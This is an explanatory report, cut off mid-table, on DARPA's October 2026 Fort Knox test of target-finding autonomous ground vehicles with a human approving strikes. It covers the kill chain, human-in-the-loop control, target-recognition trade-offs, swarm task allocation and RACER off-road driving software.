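# The October 2026 test of target-hunting ground robots at Fort Knox

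## What happened at Fort Knox and the terms needed to follow it

On 15 October 2026 four driverless off-road vehicles searched a range at Fort Knox, an Army post in Kentucky, for mock enemy targets. One found a possible target, and a simulated strike followed on a spot about 300 yards (270 metres) away. The vehicles could report what they found, but only a human operator could order the attack.

The most detailed press account is Campbell and Slayton's *Army tests autonomous robots that hunt enemy targets* (2026), published twelve days later on the military news site Task & Purpose. *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*, published by Tom's Hardware in November, draws on a blog post by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's agency for experimental technology. Most public information about the day therefore comes from its organisers. One photo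 caption in Campbell and Slayton's article calls the event a "live fire exercise", but the article's text and Tom's Hardware both describe the strike as simulated.

### Who ran it

DARPA ran the experiment, using vehicles from its RACER programme (Robotic Autonomy in Complex Environments with Resiliency), which has worked on fast off-road driving without a driver since 2021. Jason Gregory, the agency's deputy programme manager, told Campbell and Slayton that his team wanted to see how a unit might use such vehicles in Europe, how useful they would be there and what technical problems would come up. These are research questions, and DARPA is a research agency. It belongs to the Defense Department, not the Army, and does not equip troops. It pays to develop an idea until it works well enough for one of the armed services to take over, though the service may choose not to.

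The request came from US European Command (EUCOM), the headquarters responsible for American forces in Europe. According to Campbell and Slayton, EUCOM wanted to see whether autonomous vehicles could go ahead of American troops and locate enemy forces without exposing soldiers. Tom's Hardware attributes the request to "European allies", but EUCOM is the more likely source because it is an American headquarters and Gregory spoke of "a theater like EUCOM".

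The Army, which the headline features most prominently, hosted the experiment on its land. The organisers chose Fort Knox partly because the terrain resembles what American forces might meet in Europe. The Army also has a stake in the technology. Inside Unmanned Systems' *DARPA’s RACER Program Crosses Finish Line* reports that RACER spent four years experimenting with Army and Marine Corps units. But "Army tests" suggests a service trying out equipment for its own use, which better describes Project Sandhills, two weeks of trials at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, in August 2026. *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield* (Allums, 2026) describes how an Army unit, the 20th Engineer Brigade, managed that event and soldiers worked beside the companies' developers. ("Attritable" is Pentagon jargon for cheap enough to lose.) At Fort Knox the research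 agency was in charge, and a photo caption calls the result a proof of concept.

The word "hunt" is also misleading, because it doesn't distinguish between driving without a driver, finding a target and deciding to fire. Working dogs are a better comparison. *US Army developing integrated formations of robots and humans* (Judson, 2023) quotes Lt. Gen. Ross Coffman, then deputy chief of the Army's modernisation command, who suggested that battlefield robots might be like working dogs, which a human gets into position to do what only the dog can do. A pointer, for example, finds the bird and stands still, and the person with the gun decides whether to shoot. The Fort Knox vehicles worked in roughly the same way, finding targets and leaving people to decide whether to fire.

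### Vehicles, payloads, software, operators

An unmanned ground vehicle, or UGV, is a land vehicle with no one aboard. A soldier may steer it by remote control, or its own software may steer it, and it may carry a machine gun or a stretcher. DefenseScoop's *Army looking toward autonomous robots to recover its downed vehicles* includes a photograph of a Hunter Wolf UGV with a remotely operated heavy machine gun, taken at an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026. The article itself is about towing wrecks, and it mentions medical evacuation and resupply as other jobs the Army has tried.

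A UGV's payload is what it carries for its task. The four vehicles at Fort Knox had sensing, "kinetic" and "non-kinetic" payloads between them. A kinetic payload, such as a rocket or an explosive drone, does damage by physical force. A typical non-kinetic payload is a jammer, which drowns out an enemy's radio signals. Designers increasingly treat the vehicle as a chassis for interchangeable payloads. An article from Joint Base San Antonio, a military installation in Texas, quotes Overland AI, the maker of a UGV called ULTRA, on versions under development for evacuating casualties, countering drones and "terrain shaping", the military term for putting up or removing obstacles. A UGV can therefore become a weapon, or stop being one, within hours, so its outward shape is a poor guide to whether it is one.

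The autonomy stack is the layered set of programs that turns sensor data into driving decisions. At the bottom, perception software uses cameras and other sensors to identify what is ahead, such as firm grass, a ditch, a bush the vehicle can push through or a rock it can't. Planning software uses this information to pick a route, and control software turns the route into steering, throttle and braking. The stack is RACER's main product. AFCEA, an association for military electronics and communications, noted midway through the programme that DARPA was developing algorithms rather than vehicles or sensors. Inside Unmanned Systems calls the finished stack "reusable", meaning engineers can move it from one vehicle to another. DARPA considers the perception layer the programme's most significant accomplishment.

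Driving software has to detect large solid objects so the vehicle can go around them, but it doesn't have to identify an object as a tank or determine whose it is. Finding enemies takes other programs. American military research usually uses aided target recognition, which is software that marks possible targets in the sensor data for a person to judge. The two kinds of program may share a camera, but progress in one does not guarantee progress in the other, so a vehicle that crosses a forest well could still mistake a tractor for a gun carrier.

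The operator is the person who gives the robots their task, sees their reports and decides whether to attack. At Fort Knox one operator supervised all four vehicles. That ratio matters to the Pentagon because uncrewed weapons have turned out to need many people to run them, and a fleet that needed one person per robot would lose much of its appeal. Defense One's *Pentagon seeks smarter, self-organizing drones as autonomous-warfare budget is poised to skyrocket* (2026) describes two new DARPA projects meant to let a small number of people direct a far larger number of robots, one of them by having the robots form teams on their own. The article also reports that the 2027 spending proposal would raise the budget of the Pentagon's lead office for drone warfare from $226 million to $54 billion.

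### The steps of an attack

An attack on a target is a series of separate jobs, which soldiers call the kill chain and divide in various ways. Lt. Gen. Robert Rasch, who ran the Army office for rapidly fielding new technology, used a short version when he told Judson about future formations that would "find, fix, engage the enemy". A seven-step version is more useful for following what happened at Fort Knox.

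| Step | What someone or something has to settle |
|---|---|
| Move | How to reach a place from which a target might be visible |
| Search | Where to point the sensors, and for how long |
| Detect | Whether anything in the data stands out from the background |
| Identify | What the thing is, and whose |
| Decide | Whether to attack it, and with what |
| Fire | How to release the weapon and bring it onto the target |
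| Assess | What the weapon did, and whether another is necessary |

Engineers can automate any one of these and leave the rest to people. Movement is the clearest example. The Defense Department's *1st Cavalry Division tests self-driving vehicles* (2026), a short video from Fort Hood, Texas, shows a light tactical vehicle with an automated driving system. The two soldiers who describe it, a support company commander and a supply specialist, don't need it to detect or identify enemies.

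A machine can also take over search and detection, whether or not it does the driving. The U.S. Army's *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* explains that soldiers using the small drones that squads carry watch the video feed themselves, for long stretches and over large areas. (UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system, a drone with its controls.) The Army's C5ISR Center, a research organisation for sensors and communications, has worked with DARPA since 2019 on software that searches an area by itself, detects targets and follows the important ones. Soldiers would then look at the video only when the software detected something.

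Detection is easier than identification, and news reports often confuse the two. Noticing a warm patch against a cold hillside is detection. It takes progressively more detail to judge that the patch is a vehicle, that the vehicle is armoured, and that it belongs to the enemy and not to an ally or a farmer. Software can attempt all of these judgements, but a trial on a range barely tests the last and most difficult one, because nearly everything there that looks like a target is a target the organisers placed.

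Firing came under automatic control long before driving did. A guided missile steers itself after launch, although a person has chosen its target. An anti-tank mine doesn't need a person to choose its target. It explodes when it detects a vehicle by weight or magnetism, but it cannot move, search or tell friend from enemy. The Hunter Wolf at Fort Polk is nearly the opposite, a mobile machine whose gun a soldier operates remotely. Assessment can be done by either a person or a program. At Project Sandhills, for example, a drone filmed the detonation of an explosive line for clearing obstacles, and either could judge from such footage whether the way is open.

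The word "autonomous" is therefore unclear unless one knows which steps it refers to. At Fort Knox the vehicles moved by themselves, satellite images helped narrow the search, and a vehicle spotted the possible target, but the decision was left to the operator.

### Three arrangements of human control

People who write about such weapons usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

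When a person is in the loop, the machine proposes an action but doesn't carry it out until the person approves, just as a banking app may hold every payment until the customer gives a fingerprint. The Fort Knox test has a person in the loop for attacks. The operator "has to approve any type of engagement", according to DARPA material quoted by Tom's Hardware. An engagement is the use of a weapon against a chosen target.

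With a person on the loop, the machine acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. A driving instructor has this role. The pupil steers, and the instructor has a second brake pedal but doesn't use it for most of the lesson.

When no person is in or on the loop, nobody acts after the system is activated. A mousetrap works this way. Someone chooses the trap and where to set it, but after that nobody controls when it snaps or on what. A mine is a military example.

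A weapon that needs approval for every attack won't attack if its operator is distracted, overloaded or cut off by jamming. If the operator only holds a veto, the attack goes ahead, in effect without human control, unless the weapon's designers made it stop on losing contact. This is also why the number of robots per operator matters so much. One person may formally hold a veto over a hundred machines but can't watch them all.

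The labels fit individual tasks better than whole machines. DARPA (2026) uses "human-on-the-loop" for test flights in which an AI agent controls an F-16 fighter, but the phrase there refers to the flying and doesn't specify who would control the aircraft's weapons. At Fort Knox, the vehicles drove themselves under an operator's supervision, and the operator had to approve any attack. The test can therefore fairly be described as involving "autonomous robots" if the phrase refers to the driving, and "a human in control" if it refers to the attacks. The Defense Department's policy on the subject, Directive 3000.09, uses different terms and distinguishes systems by whether a human operator has selected the target.

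### Why send robots first

Armies want machines in front of their troops because the first contact with an enemy is often the deadliest. A moving force gives itself away by noise, dust and heat, while defenders can hide, measure distances beforehand and choose when to strike. The attacker may learn where they are only from the first shots or the first mine. Gen. James Rainey, then head of Army Futures Command, told an audience of soldiers in 2023, "We should never again trade blood for first contact." Rainey's examples, in Judson's report, were roadside bombs, minefields, ambushes and river crossings, where an army should not have to put soldiers on the assault bridge to find out where the enemy is.

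Scouting is the obvious first use for these robots. In DARPA's account, Stuart Young, who managed RACER, described human scouts going 12 or 15 kilometres into enemy territory and talked about giving that work to a robot. A robot that drives into an ambush is still useful, because its loss shows where the ambush is. EUCOM asked about a version of the same idea, with American troops in Europe following behind the vehicles.

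Rainey's condition was that robots should take over risk so that soldiers remain free to make the ethical decisions of combat. "We're never going to offload that on a robot", he said. This condition is harder to meet when a robot does the scouting. A scout on foot who finds the enemy can see the situation and judge it on the spot, but when a robot finds the enemy 15 kilometres ahead, the person who must judge sees only what its sensors send back, over a radio link that the enemy has good reason to jam.

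## How military robots learned to spot targets and share tasks, 2017 to 2021

At Fort Knox in October 2026, robots searched and a person decided on the attack. DARPA had tried the same division of labour in 2018 with US Marines at Twentynine Palms, a desert training base in California, under a programme named Squad X. By the end of 2021, robots had also coordinated on a large scale. DARPA's OFFSET programme put swarms of small drones and rovers under one operator, and in the Army's Project Convergence 2021, ground robots and drones checked each other's sightings. Robots' ability to recognise a hidden vehicle was much less well tested.

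### Squad X: the robot finds, the Marine fires

Squad X gave robots to infantry squads, groups of roughly a dozen people on foot. Two companies brought different systems to the first week-long test. According to DARPA's *Squad X Improves Situational Awareness, Coordination for Dismounted Units* (2018), Lockheed Martin's robots detected enemy positions, and Marines then attacked with a precision 40 mm grenade before the enemy noticed them. CACI's system searched for radio and cyber threats, which the squad could locate and attack. Lt. Col. Phil Root, the programme manager, said a squad completed a mission that would normally take a platoon, which is about three times the size.

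In the next round, in early 2019, Marines moved through open desert and mock city blocks while air and ground robots scouted ahead and watched the flanks. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes how the robots' findings appeared on the Marines' handheld devices, where a few taps let them act on a report or change the search area. "A human would be involved in any lethal action," Root said.

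The basic sequence of search, report, human decision and strike was not new in 2026. The earlier trials showed that a squad could use the robots' reports, but not that the reports were accurate. DARPA's accounts give no count of missed targets or false alarms, and in 2019 the robots carried a mixture of live and simulated sensors.

### From an image to a report

Aided target recognition starts with a sensor image, which a computer stores as a grid of numbers for brightness or heat. The target may fill very little of it. In *Multispectral-Polarization-Infrared Multi-Aperture Camouflaged Vehicle Detection*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested their software on drone pictures in which each type of vehicle filled 0.014% to 0.031% of the image on average. In a five-megapixel picture, that is a patch about 26 to 39 pixels across.

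A detector, usually a neural network trained on thousands of pictures with the vehicles marked, then examines the image. It draws a box around anything that resembles its training examples, attaches a label such as "tank", and gives the box a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score ranks the boxes, but unless engineers have checked the scores against results, 0.8 need not mean that the label is right eight times in ten.

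People set a cut-off score, called the threshold. The program then discards every box that scores below it and sends the rest to a person, typically as a cropped image with a label and a map position.

Suppose a scene contains four hidden vehicles and five harmless objects that look a little like vehicles. The detector gives the vehicles scores of 0.92, 0.81, 0.55 and 0.30, and the harmless objects 0.70, 0.45, 0.35, 0.20 and 0.15.

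| Threshold | Vehicles reported | Vehicles missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Engineers summarise such results with recall, the share of real targets that the software reports, and precision, the share of its reports that are correct. Lowering the threshold from 0.75 to 0.25 raises recall from 50% to 100% but cuts precision from 100% to 57%. One harmless object outscored two of the vehicles, so reaching 100% on both measures would require a better detector or more information.

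The right setting depends on which mistake does more harm. A unit about to drive down a road will probably want a low threshold, because a gun that the software misses may kill someone. But false alarms add up over a long search. If each vehicle's detector examines one picture a second and raises one false alarm per thousand pictures, four vehicles produce about 14 an hour, enough to affect how an operator treats the next report. The operator can reject a false alarm, but won't know about a target that fell below the threshold unless someone also watches the raw video.

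### How a team of robots divides the work

DARPA began OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics) in 2017 to let a small infantry unit direct as many as 250 drones and ground robots in a city. For the last of six field experiments, in November 2021, two teams led by Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN took their swarms to a mock town at Fort Campbell, Tennessee. DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021) reports that the teams used more than 300 vehicles combined, alongside simulated ones.

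A team of robots first needs a shared map, or two of them may search the same street while another street goes unsearched. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes Northrop Grumman's version. Whenever a vehicle recognised something, it broadcast what the thing was, where it was and which vehicle had seen it, and the other vehicles stored the message. The operator's map also used colours that faded over twenty minutes to show how long ago the swarm had looked at each place.

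The team also needs a way to divide its tasks among the robots. Usually the software gives every pairing of a robot and a task a number, such as driving time, and looks for the set of pairings with the lowest total. For example, robot A, a bridge, robot B and a hill might lie in that order along a track, and the team might need one robot watching from the bridge and another from the hill.

| | Minutes to the bridge | Minutes to the hill |
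|---|---|---|
| Robot A | 5 | 15 |
| Robot B | 4 | 6 |

A simple rule that fills the bridge first and takes the nearest robot sends B there. A must then drive 15 minutes to the hill, for a total driving time of 19 minutes. Sending A to the bridge and B to the hill lengthens B's drive but shortens A's by more, so the total falls to 11 minutes and both points have a robot after 6 minutes instead of 15.

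Two robots can be matched to two points in only two ways. Four robots and four points allow 24 combinations, and ten of each allow more than 3.6 million, but standard algorithms find the combination with the lowest total score without trying them all. Scores can reflect more than distance. If only B has a thermal camera and the job at the hill requires one, the program can give A a score for the hill high enough to rule out that match.

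In an auction, the robots themselves estimate how suitable they are for each task. In Northrop Grumman's system, a central program announced the tasks, and each vehicle replied with a bid based on its distance, battery, condition and a few other factors. The program compared the bids and assigned the work. Another company, Heron Systems, demonstrated an auction without a central program, so a vehicle out of contact with the operator could still take on work if it could reach other vehicles. Taranta and colleagues preferred the central version because it made the swarm's behaviour clearer to the operator and used less radio traffic, but if the central program failed, nobody could command the swarm.

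Raytheon BBN's team used a dispatcher program that picked the closest free vehicles with the right equipment unless the commander chose particular ones, according to Brown and Adams (2023) in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*. To inspect a building, it sent five drones, one for each side and one for the roof. A poor choice matters little when there are dozens of spare drones, but in a team of four vehicles it could leave a whole side of the search area unwatched.

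A program that assigns tasks can also control their order. Soldiers crossing dangerous ground often have one group move while another stays still and watches, then swap roles. A program can make robots do the same by holding back one vehicle's "move" task until the others report that they are in position. Taranta and colleagues built a general tool for such sequences, in which the operator links two tasks on the map and the second starts only if the first succeeds. Moving in turns is slower than driving all at once, and it depends on the vehicles' messages getting through.

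### What the swarms at Fort Campbell were looking for

Northrop Grumman's operator controlled 174 vehicles at once, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. In a run with 100 vehicles, the swarm found 600 objects of interest in about 20 minutes. An official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* estimated that scouting the site without robots would take more than a company of soldiers, usually well over a hundred people.

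But the swarm was reading printed tags, not recognising weapons or people. The organisers had put up 1,901 AprilTags, square patterns similar to QR codes, to stand for bombs, fighters, medics and other things. Each pattern has a known meaning, so a short program can read it with little risk of confusion. Some tags had a large outer pattern that gave only a general class, such as "person", and a smaller inner one, readable from closer up, that showed whether the person was hostile, friendly or harmless. The vehicles therefore didn't have to judge for themselves who was hostile, which is the hardest part of identification. The 600 finds are good evidence that the swarm covered the town quickly, but almost no evidence of how well it would recognise a real enemy.

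OFFSET showed that one operator could give orders to 174 vehicles, but keeping them running also took a commander, an engineer who monitored the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer and eight or nine support staff. The ground robots could not position themselves precisely enough to enter buildings, so the team mostly stayed in the scouting phase of the mission. Brown and Adams report satellite-positioning errors of up to five metres for vehicles less than half a metre long. In their simulations before the event, most traffic jams formed in or near the launch area.

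### Project Convergence: "is that a tank?"

The closest precedent for Fort Knox came from the Army itself. Project Convergence 2021 was a six-week experiment at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, and White Sands Missile Range, New Mexico. It had about 1,500 participants and seven scenarios, according to Thompson (2021), in *Army assesses wins, challenges as PC21 experimentation comes to a close*. In one part of it, described in Breaking Defense's *Robotic vehicles, drones coordinate recon at Army’s Project Convergence 21* (2021), four quadcopters and four robotic combat vehicles searched for the enemy together. (Defense One's *What Worked, What Didn't at Army’s Second Connect-Everything Experiment* (2021) mentions two tethered drones instead of four quadcopters.)

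The year before, the Army had given its autonomous vehicles a series of points to drive to. This time it gave them an area, and their software worked out how to search it and how to report threats. Col. Andre Abadie, who helped lead the planning, said that when one sensor registered a tank, the system could check the sighting with a drone overhead or a vehicle at another angle. The vehicles' recognition software used infrared cameras and sent images of possible targets to a command centre, where people chose the response (Thompson, 2021, *AI-enabled ground combat vehicles demonstrate agility and synergy at PC21*). Another program, Firestorm, recommended which weapon to fire.

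A second look helps because two observers seldom make the same random mistake. Suppose three observers each have a 60% chance of spotting a vehicle and a 10% chance of mistaking a particular bush for one. If the software accepts a sighting only when at least two agree, it finds the vehicle about 65% of the time and reports the bush less than 3% of the time. This calculation assumes their errors are independent. If the bush is shaped like a tank, or someone has built a dummy, all three observers may make the same mistake.

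Wang and colleagues tested a similar voting rule with three kinds of camera on one drone. Used separately, the cameras found between 52% and 62% of the camouflaged vehicles. The combined system set a very low threshold of 0.1 for each camera, then kept a sighting if two cameras agreed or if one scored it above 0.75. It found 70% of the vehicles. Of its reports, 90% were correct, compared with 87% to 92% for the separate cameras, so voting mainly reduced the number of missed vehicles.

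The Yuma demonstration showed less about how the robots would perform in combat. The Army planned it carefully, and Abadie hoped to repeat the reconnaissance at night the following year. The robots needed satellite positioning, which an enemy can jam, and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses that an enemy can detect. "I can't use LIDAR on the battlefield", Abadie told reporters. "It lights me up like a Christmas tree." He also called off-road driving without a driver "truly a hard problem", and RACER began work on it that same year. A team of four ground robots searching an area together and reporting to people was not new by the time of the Fort Knox test, so any large advance there is more likely to have been in the driving.

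### Vegetation, decoys and civilians

Yuma is a desert, but much of Europe has woods and hedges where vehicles can hide. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) measured how much concealment might affect detection. Their team, mostly from the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage. Its score, from 0 to 100, reflects how accurately it labelled vehicles and drew boxes around them. It scored 86.6 on uncamouflaged vehicles, 56.8 on camouflaged ones and 54.1 on those covered with foliage.

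The team then used an image-editing AI to add artificial camouflage to the training photographs, which raised the foliage score to 74.2. Drawing black bars across the vehicles also helped, though less, so part of the benefit came from practice with half-hidden objects. An army with far more training pictures might start from a higher score. But Stein and colleagues used mostly close-up photographs in which a person could easily see the vehicle, and the main difficulty was telling similar types apart, whereas a robot searching a treeline has to find the vehicle first.

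Vegetation also causes false alarms. In woodland, the software reported plastic tanks that weren't there when it used one of the cameras that Wang and colleagues tested. *Traditional and Recent Approaches for Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026), a review of methods for finding small objects in heat images, lists vegetation among the backgrounds that make scenes complex. Infrared cameras can also miss real targets, because bare metal gives off little infrared radiation for its temperature. In one scene from the camouflage study, the infrared camera missed a metal tank.

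Decoys are a harder problem because their makers want the software to be confident that they are real. Wang and colleagues included both metal and plastic tanks, but treated both as targets and did not test whether software could pick out a fake. A drone and a ground vehicle that compare their views of a good decoy may confirm each other's mistake. Engine heat, tracks in the mud or movement could help tell a decoy from a real vehicle, but decoy makers can imitate some of these too.

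There is even less evidence about civilians. OFFSET's tags identified harmless people in advance, and the two 2026 camouflage studies label only military vehicles, so none of this work measured how often a detector would mistake a civilian vehicle for a military one. Progress in searching has been easier to demonstrate. The U.S. Army said in August 2025 that its self-searching squad drones had worked without further human input from take-off to report at an exercise at Fort Irwin, California. A squad leader called the system "a game changer", but the Army had not yet issued the recognition software to ordinary units. Better cameras will help to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, but not in every case, because a pickup truck looks the same whether it is carrying ammunition or a family.

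## How DARPA taught vehicles to drive off-road without a driver, 2021 to 2025

In 2004 DARPA offered a cash prize for a driverless vehicle that could race across the Mojave Desert. No vehicle finished that year, but five completed a second race in 2005. The organisers had planned the route closely and the vehicles followed it by GPS, according to *RoadRunner* (Frey, Patel and colleagues, 2024). The fastest method reached 20 to 25 mph on mostly flat ground but slowed to about half that for mild bumps, according to *Model Predictive Control for Aggressive Driving Over Uneven Terrain* (Han, Liu and colleagues, 2023). Open country without such a route is harder to drive than a road. It has no lanes, and a ditch can stay out of sight until the vehicle has almost reached it. Tall grass reflects a laser much as a solid obstacle does, though a vehicle can drive through it, and a puddle looks flat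 however deep it is.

### How DARPA set up RACER

DARPA picked three teams in October 2021, from Carnegie Mellon University, the University of Washington and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL). It gave each team the same model of vehicle, a Polaris RZR off-road buggy weighing about two tons, so they competed on software. DARPA's *RACER Revs Up for Checkered Flag Goal of High-Speed, Off-Road Autonomy* (2022) lists the buggy's sensors, which include several lidars, pairs of cameras, infrared cameras and radar. Together the sensors produced four terabytes of data an hour. DARPA also shared more than 100 terabytes of data recorded over 500 kilometres of terrain, and paid two companies to build simulators where teams could test parts of their software cheaply.

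Carnegie Mellon's robotics centre had worked on earlier DARPA off-road programmes, and its RACER team, which included the University of Rochester, brought in a desert-racing team to help train its system, according to NREC's *Pushing Limits of Off-Road Autonomy in DARPA's RACER Program* (2022).

DARPA's minimum goal was to match the speed of a human driver. About every six months it brought the teams to a military training area for an experiment, and in between the teams developed their software at their own test sites. It judged progress by average speed and by how often a person had to intervene. Neither measure is enough alone, because a vehicle usually needs fewer interventions when it drives slowly.

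Intervention counts also depend on each test's rules. In one Carnegie Mellon test, the safety driver took over if the vehicle was about to hit something or had passed a waypoint without coming within four metres of it. In a Washington test, the researchers left out cases where the short-range sensors had missed an obstacle, because they were studying long-range route choice. Both rules are sensible, but counts made under them aren't comparable.

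In the second phase, which began in autumn 2023, DARPA continued with two teams, one led by Washington and one by JPL. It also added a much larger vehicle, the RACER Heavy Platform, which weighs 12 tons, is 20 feet (6 metres) long and runs on tracks. The buggy turns its front wheels like a car, while the Heavy Platform turns by running one track faster than the other. Software that could drive both would be good evidence for DARPA's claim that its autonomy software can be moved between vehicles.

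### Turning sensor data into a map

A lidar measures distance accurately, but the points it measures are farther apart at longer range. Two laser beams one degree apart are 17 centimetres apart at 10 metres and 87 centimetres apart at 50 metres, a gap wide enough to miss a rock. Cameras record much finer detail but don't measure distance directly. A pair of cameras can estimate distance by comparing two views, with an error that grows as the square of the distance. Cameras also emit nothing that an enemy could detect, unlike the lidar at Yuma.

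JPL's autonomy stack, X-Racer, combined the two. According to Frey and colleagues, a neural network first labelled each part of the camera images as trail, vegetation, rock and so on. The software then attached these labels to the laser points and collected the points in a three-dimensional grid of 20-centimetre cubes, covering a square 100 metres across with the vehicle at its centre. It flattened this grid into a map with a ground height and a risk for each cell. Hand-written rules covered awkward cases, such as trees. Anything labelled "tree" within 2.5 metres of the ground counted as an obstacle, but the software could ignore higher branches so that the vehicle could drive under them.

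Washington's TerrainNet replaced much of this sequence with a single neural network that used only cameras once trained. *TerrainNet* (Meng, Hatch and colleagues, 2023) explains that the network stored a lowest and a highest ground height for each 40-centimetre cell, with a separate layer for overhanging branches. The gap between the two ground heights helps tell a large bush from a small one. The network produced a map in about 28 milliseconds, roughly a seventh of the time a well-known method from road driving took.

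The network's accuracy varied a lot between kinds of ground. For each label, Meng and colleagues took the area where the network applied it correctly and divided that by the total area that either was given the label or should have been. A perfect map scores 1. The best version scored 0.93 for grass, 0.51 for bushes, 0.28 for rocks and 0.19 for trees. The differences arise partly because small objects are hard to place, and a rock drawn one cell away from its true position may score nothing. But rocks and trees can also wreck a vehicle, and the researchers warned that the network could miss small rocks capable of doing so.

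The onboard computer has to work quickly because the vehicle keeps moving while it processes sensor data. X-Racer took about half a second to turn sensor data into a risk map. At its top speed of 15 metres per second (34 mph), the vehicle travelled 7.5 metres in that time. JPL's RoadRunner, a neural network trained to do the same job, cut the delay to about 140 milliseconds, or about two metres of travel at that speed. If loose ground lets a vehicle slow by 4 metres per second every second, it needs another 28 metres to stop, so it has to detect a ditch from well over 30 metres away.

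### A cost for every patch of ground

To choose a route from a map of grass, rocks and slopes, the software needs a number for each patch of ground, called a cost, which is low for a firm trail, higher for a bush and very high for a tree. People can set these costs by hand. Meng and colleagues gave each kind of ground a cost and increased it for taller objects. In their vehicle tests, they also multiplied it by the square of the speed, because hitting a bush at 20 mph does more damage than hitting it at 5 mph.

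Higher speed can make some ground easier to cross. *Learning When to Jump for Off-road Navigation* (2026) describes experiments in which a vehicle accelerated and jumped a ditch that it would have had to avoid at low speed. The same software treated a metal fence as impassable at any speed. A single difficulty score for each patch of ground can't represent this, since the ditch needs different scores at low and high speeds.

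Costs set by hand take a lot of tuning, so Carnegie Mellon researchers tried to learn them from human driving instead. Their software guessed at the costs, planned a route, and compared it with the route a human driver had taken through the same ground. It then lowered the cost of ground that only the person had driven over and raised the cost of ground that only the planned route crossed. After many repetitions, the planned routes came to resemble the human ones. *Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this with about an hour of human driving. On a 1.6-kilometre course near Pittsburgh, the vehicle needed three interventions, compared with seven when costs were based only on the height of obstacles. It averaged about 7 mph. The work addressed the same problem as RACER at one of the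 RACER universities, but it was a separate project, paid for by the Army Research Laboratory and tested on a Yamaha vehicle.

The software also needs to handle rarely encountered ground with caution. Triest and colleagues trained 16 networks, whose outputs tended to be similar for familiar ground and to differ for unfamiliar ground. For example, four networks might give a patch of grass penalty scores of 1, 1, 2 and 8, and a patch of gravel 3, 3, 4 and 4. The grass has the lower average, 3 against 3.5. But if the software uses only the highest score for each patch, the grass gets 8 and the gravel 4, so the vehicle takes the gravel. On the Pittsburgh course, a cautious setting made the vehicle drive around tall grass and a bold one sent it through. Both settings led to four interventions, one more than plain averaging, so caution made the route longer without making it measurably safer.

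### Ground the sensors haven't reached

RACER's perception software predicts what probably lies out of sight and becomes more cautious when it has little evidence. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) compares this to human drivers, who don't stop at the top of every hill, because they expect the road to continue on the other side.

JPL trained RoadRunner on recordings of past drives. For each moment in a recording, software built a better map from everything the sensors had measured within a 60-second window, so nobody had to label the data by hand. JPL then trained RoadRunner to predict that map from only what the sensors had picked up at that moment. A hollow hidden behind a ridge was missing from the first view but present in later ones, so the network could learn what usually lies behind ridges.

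It worked in some cases. RoadRunner predicted the bottom of a small canyon that the lidar could not reach, and on a snowy test run TerrainNet predicted a steep descent before the slope came into view, so the vehicle slowed down. Over a whole map the results were weaker. On test ground RoadRunner found about 30% of the cells that turned out to be hazardous, and about 41% of its warnings were right. X-Racer found 32%, but only 22% of its warnings were right. These figures include distant and hidden ground, and both systems did better close to the vehicle, where mistakes matter most. A vehicle that relied on the distant part of such a map would still have to be ready to revise its route.

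A wrong prediction can be worse than none, and TerrainNet gave no measure of how uncertain its predictions were. Meng and colleagues warned that it might represent the far side of a cliff as a ramp. Han and colleagues, also at Washington, found the same weakness in how their vehicle drove. It braked sharply at the last moment at ditches whose slope was out of sight, while an expert who knew the course slowed down much earlier.

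JPL later extended its map from 50 to 100 metres in each direction, as Patel, Frey and colleagues describe in *RoadRunner M&M* (2024). The nearer part kept its 20-centimetre cells, about the width of a tyre. Farther out, the cells were 80 centimetres across, which is coarse for detecting a rut but good enough for steering around a clump of trees.

Beyond the map, a vehicle usually heads straight for its goal, which may take it into a wood or a dead end. Washington researchers and Overland AI tried to fix this with a network that finds openings in the camera image and picks a promising one near the direction of the goal, without needing to measure how far away it is. In *Long Range Navigator (LRN)* by Schmittle, Baijal and colleagues (2025), a Heavy Platform had to reach a point 660 metres away across three hills. Without the network, it drove into a treeline, got out, and then became stuck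 on the next hill, where a person had to drive it for 60 metres. With the network, it needed no help but took a detour, covering 1,435 metres instead of 942 and arriving 42 seconds later. The team ran each method only once, so the test shows that the network can help, but not how often.

### Choosing a path by trying thousands

After scoring the terrain, the software has a fraction of a second to choose a path. Washington and JPL both used a method called model predictive path integral control, or MPPI, as did Carnegie Mellon in its work on human driving. Georgia Tech had already used MPPI to drive a smaller robot car hard around a dirt track, according to *AutoRally: An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018).

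The program starts with its previous plan and makes many random variations of it, each a sequence of steering and speed commands for the next few seconds. It predicts where each would take the vehicle and adds up the penalties along that path, including one for ending far from the goal. Then it averages all the variations, giving far more weight to those with lower total penalties. The vehicle carries out the first part of the averaged plan, and the program starts again. TerrainNet's planner tried 3,000 variations each time. X-Racer's planned five seconds ahead and made a new plan 30 times a second.

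Standard MPPI gives a candidate path k with total cost Sₖ a weight proportional to exp(−Sₖ/λ), where exp is the exponential function and λ is a positive number that the engineers choose. Dividing each exponential by the sum of the exponentials for all candidates makes the weights add up to 1. Here is an example with three candidates and λ = 2.

| Steering angle | Cost S | exp(−S/2) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
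| −10° (left) | 10 | 0.00674 | 0.73 |
| 0° (straight) | 12 | 0.00248 | 0.27 |
| +10° (right) | 20 | 0.00005 | 0.005 |

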